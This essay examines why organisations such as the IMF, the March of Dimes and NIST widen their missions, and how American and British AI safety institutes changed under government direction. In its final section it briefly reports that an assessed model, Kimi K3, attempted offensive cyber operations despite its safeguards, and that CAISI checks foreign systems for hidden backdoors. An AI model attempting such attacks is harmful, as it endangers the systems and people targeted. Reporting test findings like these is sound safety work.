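# Mission expansion and survival incentives of AI standards and safety bodies

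## What mission expansion means and how AI standards and safety bodies are financed

Mission expansion occurs when an organisation adds a new field of work or a new role to those it already has. A well-documented case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and reviews its members' economic policies. *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, traces how the Fund moved beyond its four traditional concerns of exchange rates, monetary policy, public budgets and the financial sector between 2012 and 2023. The Fund's legal mandate has not changed since 1978, but its staff took up governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. By 2024, according to the Office, they had also started work on artificial intelligence.

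Some of the bodies that write AI standards or test AI models existed for decades before adding AI to their work. Others are only a few years old, and their task has already changed. Outsiders often attribute these changes to self-preservation, arguing that the organisation needed a new reason to exist and AI provided one. That may be right in some cases, but several other explanations fit many of the same facts, and people disagree about them partly because they use terms loosely.

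### Mandate, operational scope and "creep"

An organisation's mandate is the set of tasks that a treaty, statute, charter or ministerial order formally gives it. Its operational scope is what its staff actually work on, which can differ from the mandate for years. Liu, in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, measured operational scope using 630,500 job postings from 234 international organisations, dated 2007 to 2024. Education has been at the core of the formal mandate of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, since its foundation, yet the weight of education in its postings has declined. Job postings are reasonably good evidence of scope because a misleading one attracts the wrong candidates, but they show what an organisation hires for and can miss changes in the work of existing staff. The IMF had no better data on its own work. Its Independent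 Evaluation Office found that the Fund's time-recording system did not systematically track which policy areas staff worked on, so the share of the budget spent on newer fields was unknown.

Definitions of "mandate" differ. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office includes both the Fund's treaty and the decisions of its Executive Board. In 2012 the Board decided that the Fund's reviews of a country should cover any policy that can significantly affect the country's balance of payments or domestic stability. Fund staff call such policies "macrocritical", and nearly any policy can qualify. By the Office's definition, this decision changed the mandate, whereas a narrower definition that includes only the treaty would treat it as a change in operational scope. The narrower definition is more helpful for studying why organisations expand because it separates treaty amendments, which governments make,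 from Board decisions, which may begin as proposals from the organisation's own management.

Critics call expansion "mission creep" when it goes beyond what the mandate or the members intended. The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control* traces the term to a press report from Somalia of 12 February 1993. The report was about a US-led military mission to halt clan warfare and deliver aid, whose soldiers had ended up digging wells and rebuilding houses. The phrase was being applied to international organisations by 2001, when Foreign Affairs published Jessica Einhorn's essay *The World Bank's Mission Creep*.

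The term "mission creep" usually implies criticism, and whether the criticism is fair depends on whose intentions for the organization count. In April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the IMF of mission creep because of its work on climate, gender and social issues. A year earlier, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office had found that this expansion was consistent with the Fund's legal framework. It had also found a consensus among members that the newer fields were relevant, though they differed about how far the Fund should go. These positions are compatible because the evaluators were describing the membership as a whole, while Bessent was speaking for one member, the largest. Some scholars use the term neutrally. *Global Governance Unbound?* (2024) defines mission creep as the addition of new areas of competence, so evidence of it in that sense does not show that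 anyone overstepped.

Goal succession is a narrower idea. It occurs when an organisation reaches or loses its goal and adopts a new one so that it can continue. The usual example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1938 to lead the fight against polio. In 1955 the Salk vaccine proved effective, and the foundation had to either close or find something else to do. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* points to *The Volunteers*, a 1957 book in which David Sills of Columbia University examined the foundation's devoted volunteers, who now needed a new cause. According to Baghdady and Maddock (2008), the foundation first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support. It recovered after narrowing its mission to birth defects, and it still exists as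 the March of Dimes. Taking on more work can therefore be the wrong way for an organisation to secure its survival.

### Growth in scope and other kinds of growth

*Global Governance Unbound?*, a study of the IMF's working papers, distinguishes four of the things people mean by "expansion". An organisation can gain members, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) did until its membership was nearly universal. It can gain authority over its existing members. The WTO, for example, could constrain states far more than the trade agreement that preceded it. The number of organisations can rise. Finally, an organisation can widen the scope of its work, which is mission expansion as defined above.

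The scope of a body's work can change without a matching change in its membership or budget. In recent years, international courts have interpreted their own powers more cautiously after governments complained, but they had not lost members. The IMF widened its scope while its budget stayed mostly flat in real terms.

The distinction matters a great deal for the survival explanation, the claim that an organisation took on new work because its leaders or staff wanted to protect its existence, budget or relevance. Supporters of this explanation often base it on evidence about one kind of growth and test it on another. Classic theories of bureaucracy hold that officials want bigger budgets and more staff. Researchers can check that by studying budgets, but a budget can grow while the work stays the same. Other research shows that officials of international organisations help to found new ones,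 but growth in the number of organisations does little to explain why an existing body would enter a new field. Research also describes organisations that cope with crowded fields by giving up contested tasks and trying to monopolise a niche. Since a wish to survive can also lead an organisation to contract, someone who has shown that an organisation wanted to survive still has to show why it grew.

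The IMF shows how the kinds of growth can conflict. In 2021 its Board approved extra money for newer fields, but only once and less than management had requested. If officials took up climate and gender to enlarge the budget, they gained little. A flat budget does not rule out that they wanted to stay relevant.

The number of government AI institutes has grown since 2023. These bodies also differ in authority: the European Union's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act, while the British and American institutes test and advise. Neither the growth in number nor the difference in authority directly shows whether any one institute has widened its mission, or why.

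### Who pays, and who can close the door

A principal is a body, such as a legislature, a ministry or the member states, that gives an organisation its authority and money and can take them back. A member state or funder that matters far more than the rest is the major principal, as the United States is at the IMF. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) puts the US share of the votes at roughly 16%, which in effect gives it a veto because major decisions need an 85% majority. Principals do use their power to withdraw support, as when President Trump withdrew the United States from 66 international bodies early in his second term.

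Five kinds of body matter for AI standards and safety or serve as the main comparison cases. They answer to different principals and would decline in different ways.

| Kind of body | Who pays | Who can close it | What losing relevance would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty alliance (NATO) | Member states, mostly by maintaining their own forces, partly through common budgets | The members together; any one of them can leave | The shared threat fades; members leave or make their plans elsewhere |
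| Intergovernmental agency (UNESCO, IMF) | Members' dues and donors' gifts; at the IMF, chiefly income from lending | The members together; a large payer can cripple it alone | Members withdraw or take the problem to another body; at the IMF, few countries borrow |
| Government AI institute (British, American) | One government, through a parent department | The minister in charge, or the legislature that votes the money | Developers stop sharing models; ministers stop asking for advice |
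| Standards organisation (the International Organization for Standardization, ISO) | Membership fees and, often, sales of standards | Its members | Experts stay away; firms and regulators follow other documents |
| Non-profit or industry consortium that tests AI (METR, MLCommons) | Donors, foundations or member companies | Its board; in practice, its main funders | Developers refuse access; nobody uses its tests |

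Funding totals don't show how freely a body can spend. Many intergovernmental agencies depend partly on earmarked funding, which donors restrict to a named purpose. A donor who earmarks money for AI can lead an agency to start working on it without a change to the agency's mandate or a vote by the other members.

The AI institutes are the most exposed of the five because each depends on a single funder. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* describes their finances as of 2024. The British institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than £100 million of initial investment and a commitment to keep its yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and had $10 million for 2024/25, which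 Congress would have to renew each year. Canada had set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Those sums are now out of date, and the British and American governments have renamed their institutes, but each institute still depends on one government. The EU AI Office is a partial exception. It started with €46.5 million from existing budgets, and the Centre for Future Generations expected its funding to be stable because it is backed by legislation. Only a legislature can repeal a statute, whereas a minister can quickly undo a ministerial order.

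How a body is funded also affects what a survival motive would look like. An institute with a single funder survives by doing what that funder values, so it will behave almost the same whether it is trying to survive or simply following orders. A standards organisation funded by fees and sales has many small payers, none of which controls it, so the same motive would look more like a search for customers. The IMF falls in between. Its income comes largely from what borrowers pay, so the fall in demand for its loans in the 2000s threatened its income as well as its standing, yet one government can block its major decisions.

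### Four explanations and where they part

Four explanations compete for any given expansion:

1. Leaders or staff take on new work because they want to protect the organisation's existence, budget or relevance.
2. Governments, or other principals, decide on the new work and the organisation carries it out.
3. The organisation has portable assets, meaning skills, procedures and structures built for one task that also serve another, so extending it is easier than starting afresh.
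4. Staff act from expertise and conviction: they believe the new problem matters and that they know how to deal with it.

Real cases mix them. Liu combines the first two, arguing that officials take the initiative but steer towards whatever the major principal currently cares about. In Liu's account, officials want secure careers and work of consequence, and both depend on the major principal's attention. When the same decision brings in money and serves the organisation's purpose, it will be very hard to tell whether officials acted from self-interest or conviction.

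Still, the explanations differ on some observable points, including the order of events. If governments decide, an instruction or an offer of money should come before the work. But the date of the first proposal is weaker evidence than it seems, because an official who correctly guesses what a powerful government will want next also moves first. According to the IMF evaluation, the Managing Director initiated all five new strategies, but most members of the Executive Board believed that the Managing Director and a few key member states had together largely driven the choices.

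The survival explanation is also stronger when a threat came before the expansion, as it did for the polio foundation, which faced an obvious one. It is much weaker for an organisation with a secure budget and no rival. Defenders of the explanation can reply that officials always worry about relevance, but if every worry counts as a threat, no expansion could be evidence against the explanation.

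A body that fears for its future should also seldom turn down work that someone will support, whereas one guided by its expertise should decline work it does badly. One of the IMF's filters is whether the Fund has the expertise to advise on an issue. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office judged the Fund's filters to be a fairly low hurdle, and noted that none of the newer fields had so far lost its status as relevant to the Fund's reviews. Restraint came from outside at least once. One of Liu's interviewees recalled that the Fund's leadership wanted to work on vaccines but met resistance from the United States, which thought the subject too far from the Fund's competence.

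The last difference is in what happens when support is withdrawn. Staff who act from conviction can be expected to try to keep the new work. *Global Governance Unbound?* argues that new work creates specialists and beneficiaries who will defend it, so there is reason to expect some resistance whatever the motive. The IMF nevertheless gave up much of its new work. Doubts had already arisen under the Biden administration, before Bessent's criticism. Within months of that criticism, do Rosario reported in *IMF to revamp key unit as U.S. objects to climate, gender stance*, the Fund was planning to merge its climate and gender units into a new division. By then the Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, who had championed a larger environmental role, was telling people that the Fund had no climate experts. In April 2026 Bessent declared the two sides "very aligned", and by October, GZERO Media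 reported, the US Treasury was welcoming the removal of certain issues from the Fund's work programme.

This retreat is hard to reconcile with conviction as the main motive, at least at the top of the organisation. It doesn't help distinguish survival from government control, since both predict that the Fund would give way to a member with a veto. Cases in which the major principal is indifferent are more informative, because a body that merely follows orders would not expand, while one moved by conviction might.

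## The case that organisations expand in order to survive

The survival explanation took its modern form between the 1950s and the 1970s, in research on government departments and charities. It starts with what the people inside an organisation would lose if the work ran out.

### From a job to a new task

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1964) assumed only that officials act from self-interest at least part of the time. He studied what he called bureaus, large organisations whose full-time staff live mainly on their salaries and whose output is not sold in a market. The US State Department and the Catholic Church are both bureaus by this definition. Survival is a problem for a bureau because, without a market, it has no figure comparable to a firm's profits to prove that it is worth its cost. Its leaders therefore have to persuade somebody that it is.

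Three years later, Downs (1967) concluded in *Inside Bureaucracy* that a bureau survives only while it can show some group with influence over funding that its services are worthwhile. It can keep doing so, he argued, only if it takes on "new and more viable functions before it is too late". *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) quotes both passages as examples of the common view that organisations must adapt to survive, then tests that view against the record of American agencies.

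Downs listed power, income, prestige, security and convenience among officials' motives, but also loyalty to an institution, pride in excellent work and a wish to serve the public. When demand for the organisation's old work disappears, all of these are at risk. Ambitious officials lose their next promotion and public-spirited ones lose their means of doing good, so both have reason to look for something else the organisation could do. Much of this explanation's appeal is that it doesn't require officials to be cynical.

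Officials will not all look equally hard for a new field. Those Downs calls climbers want more power, income and prestige, and one way to get them is to enlarge the post they already hold. Conservers want security and oppose change because they might lose what they have. Other officials mix self-interest with loyalty to a policy (zealots), an organisation (advocates) or society at large (statesmen). A new field suits climbers at any time, but conservers are likely to resist it until staying put looks more dangerous than moving. This is one reason to expect expansion to follow a threat.

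Downs also thought that, as bureaus age, they write more rules, become harder to change, shift their goals from doing the job well to maintaining the organisation, and widen the scope of their functions. "As with politicians, few die and none retire," he wrote. *A Critical Review of Classic Comparative Bureaucracy Literature* (Campbell, 2013) summarises the same shift in goals as a cause of conservatism. Growing inertia seems to conflict with growing scope, and the 1964 paper, which was limited to 3,300 words, does not reconcile them. Perhaps adding a department disturbs staff less than reforming existing ones would.

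Downs also gave a reason for growth besides self-preservation. He argued that each bureau tries to establish and enlarge a "territory" of policy because other bodies working on neighbouring problems keep making decisions that disrupt its own. Officials may therefore expand into a field to gain some control over their surroundings, even when their agency's survival is not at risk.

### A budget model with numbers

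In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, William Niskanen (1968) replaced Downs's long list of motives with the single aim of maximising the bureau's total budget. He argued that officials' salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget, as does the ease of managing or changing the bureau. The budget can therefore serve as a proxy for all these motives, even for officials who mainly want to make changes in the public interest.

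His other assumption is that a bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole programme for a whole budget, which the sponsor can only accept or reject. A shop's customer, by contrast, buys by the unit and stops when the next unit isn't worth its price.

Suppose the sponsor values an output of Q units at 100Q − Q², measured in money, and each unit costs 60 to produce. One more unit is then worth 100 − 2Q, which falls as output grows. Output is efficient when one more unit is worth what it costs, so 100 − 2Q = 60 and Q = 20. Twenty units are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, so the sponsor would gain 400 if it paid only the cost.

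The head of the bureau wants the largest budget instead. The sponsor will pay no more than the output is worth to it, so the most it will grant for Q units is 100Q − Q². That sum peaks at 2,500 for 50 units, but 50 units would cost 3,000, so the bureau could not deliver them. The head therefore chooses the largest output whose cost the budget covers. Setting 100Q − Q² equal to 60Q gives Q = 40 and a budget of 2,400.

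| Output | Worth to the sponsor, and so the largest budget it will grant | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |

The bureau produces twice the efficient amount. The second twenty units are worth 800 and cost 1,200, and the loss of 400 cancels the gain on the first twenty. The bureau makes too many units, but it makes each one as cheaply as it can, so an auditor would find no waste. The bureau does waste money when costs are low. At 40 a unit, it would stop at 50 units, because the sponsor places no value on any more, and collect 2,500 for work that costs 2,000. The result depends on a sponsor that doesn't know the true costs and has no other supplier.

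The model predicts how much of a single product the bureau will make, so it doesn't explain why a bureau would move into a new field. Niskanen acknowledged this, listing bureaus with several products among the extensions economists still had to work out.

Niskanen's treatment of changing demand is a little closer to mission expansion. If the sponsor becomes more enthusiastic and values Q units at 110Q − Q², the efficient output rises by 5 units, but the bureau's output rises by 10 and its budget grows to 3,000. Niskanen therefore expected officials to spend a significant part of their time promoting their work. If the sponsor's enthusiasm falls, so that it values Q units at 70Q − Q², the bureau's output drops to 10 units and its budget to 600, which gives its head a strong reason to offer the sponsor something else.

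But a bureau has the same reason to expand when business is good. A second product with the original figures would add 2,400 to the budget whether or not the first was in decline. Taken alone, budget maximisation gives every bureau a motive to enter every field at all times, so it can't explain why a particular body enters AI in a particular year. To explain that, the survival account also needs a threat to the old work, a sponsor willing to pay for the new work, and some reason to buy it from this organisation. Niskanen thought that American government severely limited new outputs from existing bureaus. He wanted to lift those limits because he thought that letting bureaus expand into each other's fields would cure bloated budgets, since they would compete for work and legislatures could compare the results.

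Niskanen's model fits a government AI institute, which has one sponsor and a yearly budget, better than a standards organisation that sells copies of its documents. He called organisations funded partly by sales "mixed" bureaus, gave the Post Office as an example, and also left them for later work.

### Pay and interesting work

A bigger budget may do little for the officials who are supposed to seek it. Government pay usually follows grade and length of service, on scales that apply across many agencies, so an official who doubles an agency's budget does not double their own salary. Niskanen offered no figures on how officials gain from larger budgets. As evidence, he observed that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets, and he conceded that critical tests of his assertions were hard to devise.

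The objection only partly weakens the argument, because salary is one item on Niskanen's list and Downs's climbers can advance in other ways. Growth creates new units that need directors, so it improves the chances of promotion even where pay scales stay fixed. But this reply weakens the link between the motive and the budget, because management can create a new senior post without a larger budget by shifting money from old work to new.

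The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued this point much more forcefully in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), asking which budget officials would want to maximise. An agency's running costs cover its own staff and offices, whereas its total budget may include large grants that it passes on. He complained that Downs and Niskanen shifted between such meanings of "budget" without noticing that they have different implications. Officials gain little from a larger sum that only passes through their agency. The complaint has less force for an agency that spends nearly everything on its own staff, because the two budgets are then almost the same.

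Dunleavy's second argument is that each senior official has some reason to leave the fight for more money to others, because growth benefits the whole staff but the senior officials who fight for it bear most of the effort and risk. They can more easily get a better kind of work, with more policy and less routine, in a small unit close to ministers. They will reshape the bureau to get it, and may gladly hand routine tasks, and the money for them, to another body. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping.

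Bureau-shaping is a strong argument against budget maximisation, but it also implies that officials have a different selfish reason to enter new fields. AI is novel and ministers care about it, so it is the sort of subject a bureau-shaper would want. Bureau-shaping also fits the IMF, which widened its scope on a flat budget, better than Niskanen's model does. It supports the survival explanation less well, because officials who want interesting work will seek it even when nothing threatens them, and may even let part of the organisation go. Outsiders would also struggle to distinguish an official who finds a subject fascinating from one who is convinced that it matters.

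### Dependence on outside money

*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by the American organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, is the main text of resource dependence theory. It focuses on the outsiders who control what an organisation needs, rather than on what officials want. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that no organisation produces everything it needs to survive, so it has to get money, staff, information and approval from others. Whoever controls a supply that is vital and hard to replace gains influence over what the organisation does. Its managers can comply or try to reduce the dependence, for instance by finding other suppliers.

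A new field of work can please an organisation's existing funder or attract another, so that losing the first is no longer fatal. This supplies part of what Niskanen's model lacks by explaining the direction and timing of expansion. Organisations expand towards newly available money when their existing funding looks unsafe. It also means that a change in a funder's priorities can threaten an organisation even if its task is unfinished.

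Julia Gray, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in the summary of a talk that many international economic organisations had widened their scope to seek finance from bodies such as the European Union and the international financial institutions, and then often failed to put the additions into practice. Staff who cared mainly about the new work would presumably try to do it, so expansion that stays on paper suggests that money was the motive. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a weak secretariat can also sincerely promise more than it is able to deliver.

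### The March of Dimes

The polio charity that became the March of Dimes is a good test because its leaders saw the threat coming and recorded how they chose a new task. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis was funded by small gifts from tens of millions of Americans and had some 3,100 county chapters. Basil O'Connor, Franklin Roosevelt's former law partner, had run it from the start. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) recounts that when Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951, O'Connor saw that success would end the need for its polio work. Over lunch with Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the American Red Cross, he compared himself to the head of General Motors and said that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He invited Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future.

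The foundation began looking for a cause to replace polio while its original work was as urgent as ever. Time gives nearly 58,000 American cases for 1952, the worst year of the epidemic.

After Glasser joined the staff in 1953, the foundation commissioned research on itself. Early in 1954 the Gallup organisation asked 2,000 people what they knew of the foundation and which other health problems they thought important. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and another 1,000 members of the public. The researchers found that the foundation was the strongest voluntary health organisation in the country, and that it could probably move into other health programmes if it kept its local chapters and its middle-class core of volunteers. David Sills's *The Volunteers*, which grew out of the Columbia research, appeared a year before the foundation announced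 its choice, so it is better evidence of what held the volunteers together than of how the change turned out.

O'Connor took the surveys as permission to continue. He said it would be "a criminal disservice" to the American people to discontinue an organisation with so much experience, popularity and scientific knowledge. Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new programme. An essential one was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, because only such a problem would suit a charity that asked everybody for a small donation. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, found a 1954 letter in the foundation's archives in which Glasser told O'Connor that people gave out of "fantasy hope", and that even a slight promise that research would one day remove the problem would be enough to sustain that hope.

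The options included old age, mental illness, arthritis, juvenile delinquency, dental health and the common cold. O'Connor seems to have leaned towards mental illness at first. In an oral history at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that on 12 April 1955, the day the vaccine's success was announced, he called mental health the country's greatest single problem and told reporters that the foundation was considering it.

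O'Connor, Glasser and two colleagues made the choice at a meeting in the Bahamas in November 1956. They agreed that old age was a huge public health concern but turned it down. O'Connor thought that the public saw it as a welfare matter, that it would bore the chapters and that it offered no clear path for research. Mental illness carried a stigma that would make fundraising hard, and nobody knew what volunteers could usefully do about it. Arthritis and birth defects looked more like polio because both disabled children and called for similar rehabilitation. Thomas Rivers, who had built the foundation's virus research programme, added that a virus might cause arthritis.

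O'Connor announced the expanded programme in July 1958, and the foundation's name no longer included the words "Infantile Paralysis". He described it as a "flexible force" that could meet new health problems. Dron writes that O'Connor had prepared for reporters to ask whether this was "a blank check to do whatever you choose".

Donors were not persuaded. Gifts had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and, by Dron's account, began to fall before the results of the vaccine trial were out. By 1958, according to Baghdady and Maddock, revenue was down to $35 million. A year later the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor stopped paying for that care in 1960, which many volunteers found wrenching.

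The move into arthritis also led to a dispute with an existing arthritis charity, which asked the foundation to stay out of the field for a year. O'Connor replied that "individual diseases are not the personal property of individual organizations". In 1964 he left the field to a reorganised Arthritis Foundation, whose new president had been his director of medical care. O'Connor's 1965 campaign, the first to concentrate on birth defects, brought the first increase in donations from the public in a decade.

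Much of this record supports the survival explanation. O'Connor began with an organisation that needed a problem, and Glasser's criteria included how well a problem would raise money. The four men rejected old age although they thought it very important. They also went ahead with birth defects even though staff expected to have to turn away the largest group of affected children because medicine could not help them. Dron calls this a strong argument against choosing birth defects.

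But survival doesn't explain everything in the record. Glasser looked for problems that other national agencies were neglecting. O'Connor insisted that the foundation had a duty to finish the work on polio, and leaders who only wanted to keep every source of income would probably not have given up arthritis. Dron points out that genes and developmental faults proved even harder to eliminate than germs, which secured the programme's future. Baghdady and Maddock report that the leaders preferred problems that had solutions, so the new mission's long life looks more like an accident than the result of O'Connor choosing a goal he could never reach.

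The wish to keep the foundation going best explains why O'Connor looked for a new task, but it does little to explain which task he found. To explain that, one has to know that the foundation already had volunteers who liked helping children and laboratories that studied viruses. These resources only partly suited the new work, and O'Connor had to hire specialists in both new fields.

### Six agencies and one epidemic

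Officials can also compete for a new field when their organisation is in no danger. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations (2012)* describes how six international agencies came to run separate AIDS programmes before UNAIDS, the joint United Nations programme on the disease. In 1986 Halfdan Mahler, who led the World Health Organization (WHO), set up an AIDS programme there and authorised its staff to seek money beyond the regular budget. They raised $37 million the next year, and by 1990 they had agreements to set up programmes in 155 of the WHO's 166 member states.

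Five other bodies, including UNESCO, the World Bank and the children's agency UNICEF, started their own AIDS programmes, each based on its existing expertise, and competed with the WHO for donors' money. Governments supported this at first, but they lost patience after the Cold War, when several donor countries were in recession and eastern Europe was also asking for aid. In 1993 they called for a single new body to take over all the AIDS work.

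The six rival agencies quickly united against the idea. Donors threatened to cut their funding, but the threat was not credible because governments needed the agencies' knowledge and contacts in affected countries. The donors eventually let the agencies design the new body. That body, UNAIDS, was in place by 1996, and the agencies had given themselves permanent seats on its board.

The agencies' entry into AIDS work is weak evidence about their motives. The epidemic was spreading, with 17,000 reported cases in 71 countries by 1985, and many governments knew too little about it or found it too awkward to discuss. The UN General Assembly named the WHO the lead agency in 1987. Donors were paying for the programmes, so officials would have acted the same way whether they were seeking funding or doing what governments wanted.

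In 1993, however, the donors wanted the agencies to give up their separate programmes, and staff fought to keep them. That resistance is much better evidence of self-interest, although according to the study the officials also wanted the needs of the sick, rather than the interests of funders, to guide the work. It is also evidence about defending a place in a field rather than entering one. Nothing in the study suggests that any of the six agencies would have closed without its AIDS programme. Resource dependence explains the resistance well enough, since staff stood to lose money and influence over a growing field, but that loss was hardly a matter of survival.

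## The case that governments decide, and the American and British AI institutes

In the 1990s, donor governments could not impose their own design on UNAIDS because they needed the agencies they were trying to rein in. A government can more easily change a body inside one of its own ministries. Legislatures and ministers create such bodies, rename them, and enlarge or shrink them. On this view, a changed mission reflects what legislatures and ministers wanted, regardless of what the staff wanted.

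### From the National Bureau of Standards to NIST

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 to maintain the country's units of measurement and to test materials and instruments. By the 1980s, many members of Congress worried that American manufacturers were losing ground to Japanese ones. A trade act of 1988 renamed the Bureau the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and widened its remit beyond measurement to include helping industry turn research into products. The act also created the Advanced Technology Program, which paid part of the cost of risky research in private firms, and centres to advise small manufacturers, which grew into the Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

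Little evidence supports the survival explanation here. The Bureau was not running out of things to measure, and the main advocate of its new role was a senator, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. The new tasks were also not an obvious use of the Bureau's skills, since running a grant programme for companies has little in common with calibrating instruments. NIST did gain from the change, as the Advanced Technology Program's budget grew from $10 million in 1990 to more than $300 million in 1995. But an organisation can benefit from a decision it never asked for, so this growth is weak evidence that the change was NIST's idea.

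Later attempts to cut NIST back are better evidence of who was in charge. After Republicans won the House in 1994, they tried to abolish the Advanced Technology Program, which many of them saw as a subsidy to big companies. They also tried to abolish the whole Commerce Department, which includes NIST. The department survived, but the programme shrank. In 2007 Congress replaced it with a smaller one, which lost its funding a few years later. When President Trump proposed in 2017 to end federal support for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, Congress kept funding it. NIST kept each of its newer tasks as long as Congress was willing to fund it.

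NIST explains its AI work in much the same way. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) attributes that work to congressional mandates, executive orders, federal policies and the needs of industry and other outsiders, and mentions the agency's own expertise last. This would not convince a sceptic, since any agency has reasons to present its work as authorised, but readers can check the claim against a chronology of events.

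### Principals and agents

Principal-agent theory is the general form of the argument. An agent works on behalf of a principal who lacks the time or skill to do the job. The principal takes a risk, because the agent may want something else and usually knows more about the work. Niskanen's budget model, in which the sponsor doesn't know what anything costs, is an extreme version. In the 1980s several American political scientists argued that legislatures are in a much stronger position than Niskanen's sponsor. They can write an agency's duties into law, set its budget each year, demand reports and have a say in who leads it. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz added in 1984 that legislators don't have to watch an agency constantly, because firms and citizens who dislike what it does will complain to them.

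This kind of control can work without visible intervention. Suppose an agency's staff value a project of their own at 3, and a minister who noticed it would impose a loss worth 10 on them, for instance by cutting posts. If the chance of the minister noticing is p, the expected loss is 10p, so the staff will drop the project whenever p is above 0.3. An outsider would then see an agency that always follows government policy and a minister who never intervenes. But the outsider would see the same thing if the minister took no interest in the agency and its staff happened to agree with the policy.

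Barry Weingast and Mark Moran relied on this point in their 1983 study of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. They argued that the Commission had been doing what the senators who oversaw it wanted in the 1970s, and that it retreated when senators with other views replaced them. The usual account was that it had run out of control until Congress restrained it. Terry Moe objected in 1987 that Weingast and Moran had neglected the president and the agency itself. His objection is important for the American AI institute because it answers to both the president and Congress, who can want different things.

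The claim that governments decide would be empty if an institute's obedience and its initiative both confirmed it. It would count against the claim if an institute started a new line of work without instructions, continued it after an order to stop, or found money that its government had not offered.

### The American institute since 2023

The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023, according to EA Crux Project, an online knowledge base. Leading AI developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute, which had no power to compel them. No statute required the institute to exist, which made it quick to set up but vulnerable to a change of government. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had given the institute much of its work.

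In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the change as his plan, made under Trump's direction. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would stay inside NIST and become industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI.

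CAISI kept much of the old work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous capabilities, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But Lutnick also told it to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including possible hidden backdoors, to follow the state of international competition, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, Chris MacKenzie called the result a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That description fits the testing, but opposing foreign regulation is closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement.

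The centre's priorities changed accordingly. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, listed five focus areas (NIST, 2026): spreading the use of AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two are recognisably about risk, and none of the five mentions safety.

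The centre then lost two directors within months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he started, and links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

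While Fall was in charge, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Later the same month, the Commerce Department took the details of the agreements off its website without explanation, Transformer reports.

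The centre still published some work after June, despite reports that it had stopped. Transformer writes that the administration halted publication of the centre's model assessments that month. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. CAISI and the British institute then published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST noted that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invited comments on draft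 guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

In 2024 the institute published results of tests on American models. The assessments released after June 2026 are of Chinese models, so the restriction probably applied to reports about American developers. If so, the administration continued to release work that suited its interest in competing with China and held back work that might embarrass American companies. The institute's staff would be very unlikely to have made that choice if they had been free to decide.

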